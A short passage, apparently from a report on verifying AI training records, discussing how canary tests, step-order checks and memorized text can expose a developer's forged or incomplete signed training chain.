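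Tests on the final weights also rely on different assumptions. Suppose Fernhill could make the obfuscated program sign anything, and created a flawless chain for a model trained on other data. Replaying steps with the same program would be pointless, but a regulator's canaries could still expose the mismatch. The order test could too, if the order came from a public lottery.

A positive result can also show where to look for a fault in an otherwise convincing record. If the model recites 120 consecutive words from an article and the chain contains no fingerprint of any part of the passage, the verifier has good reason to examine the starting weights, the update program and the security of the signing software. Replaying another few hundred random steps would probably be less useful, because the steps could all be genuine and the model could have memorized the passage before the first recorded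 step.
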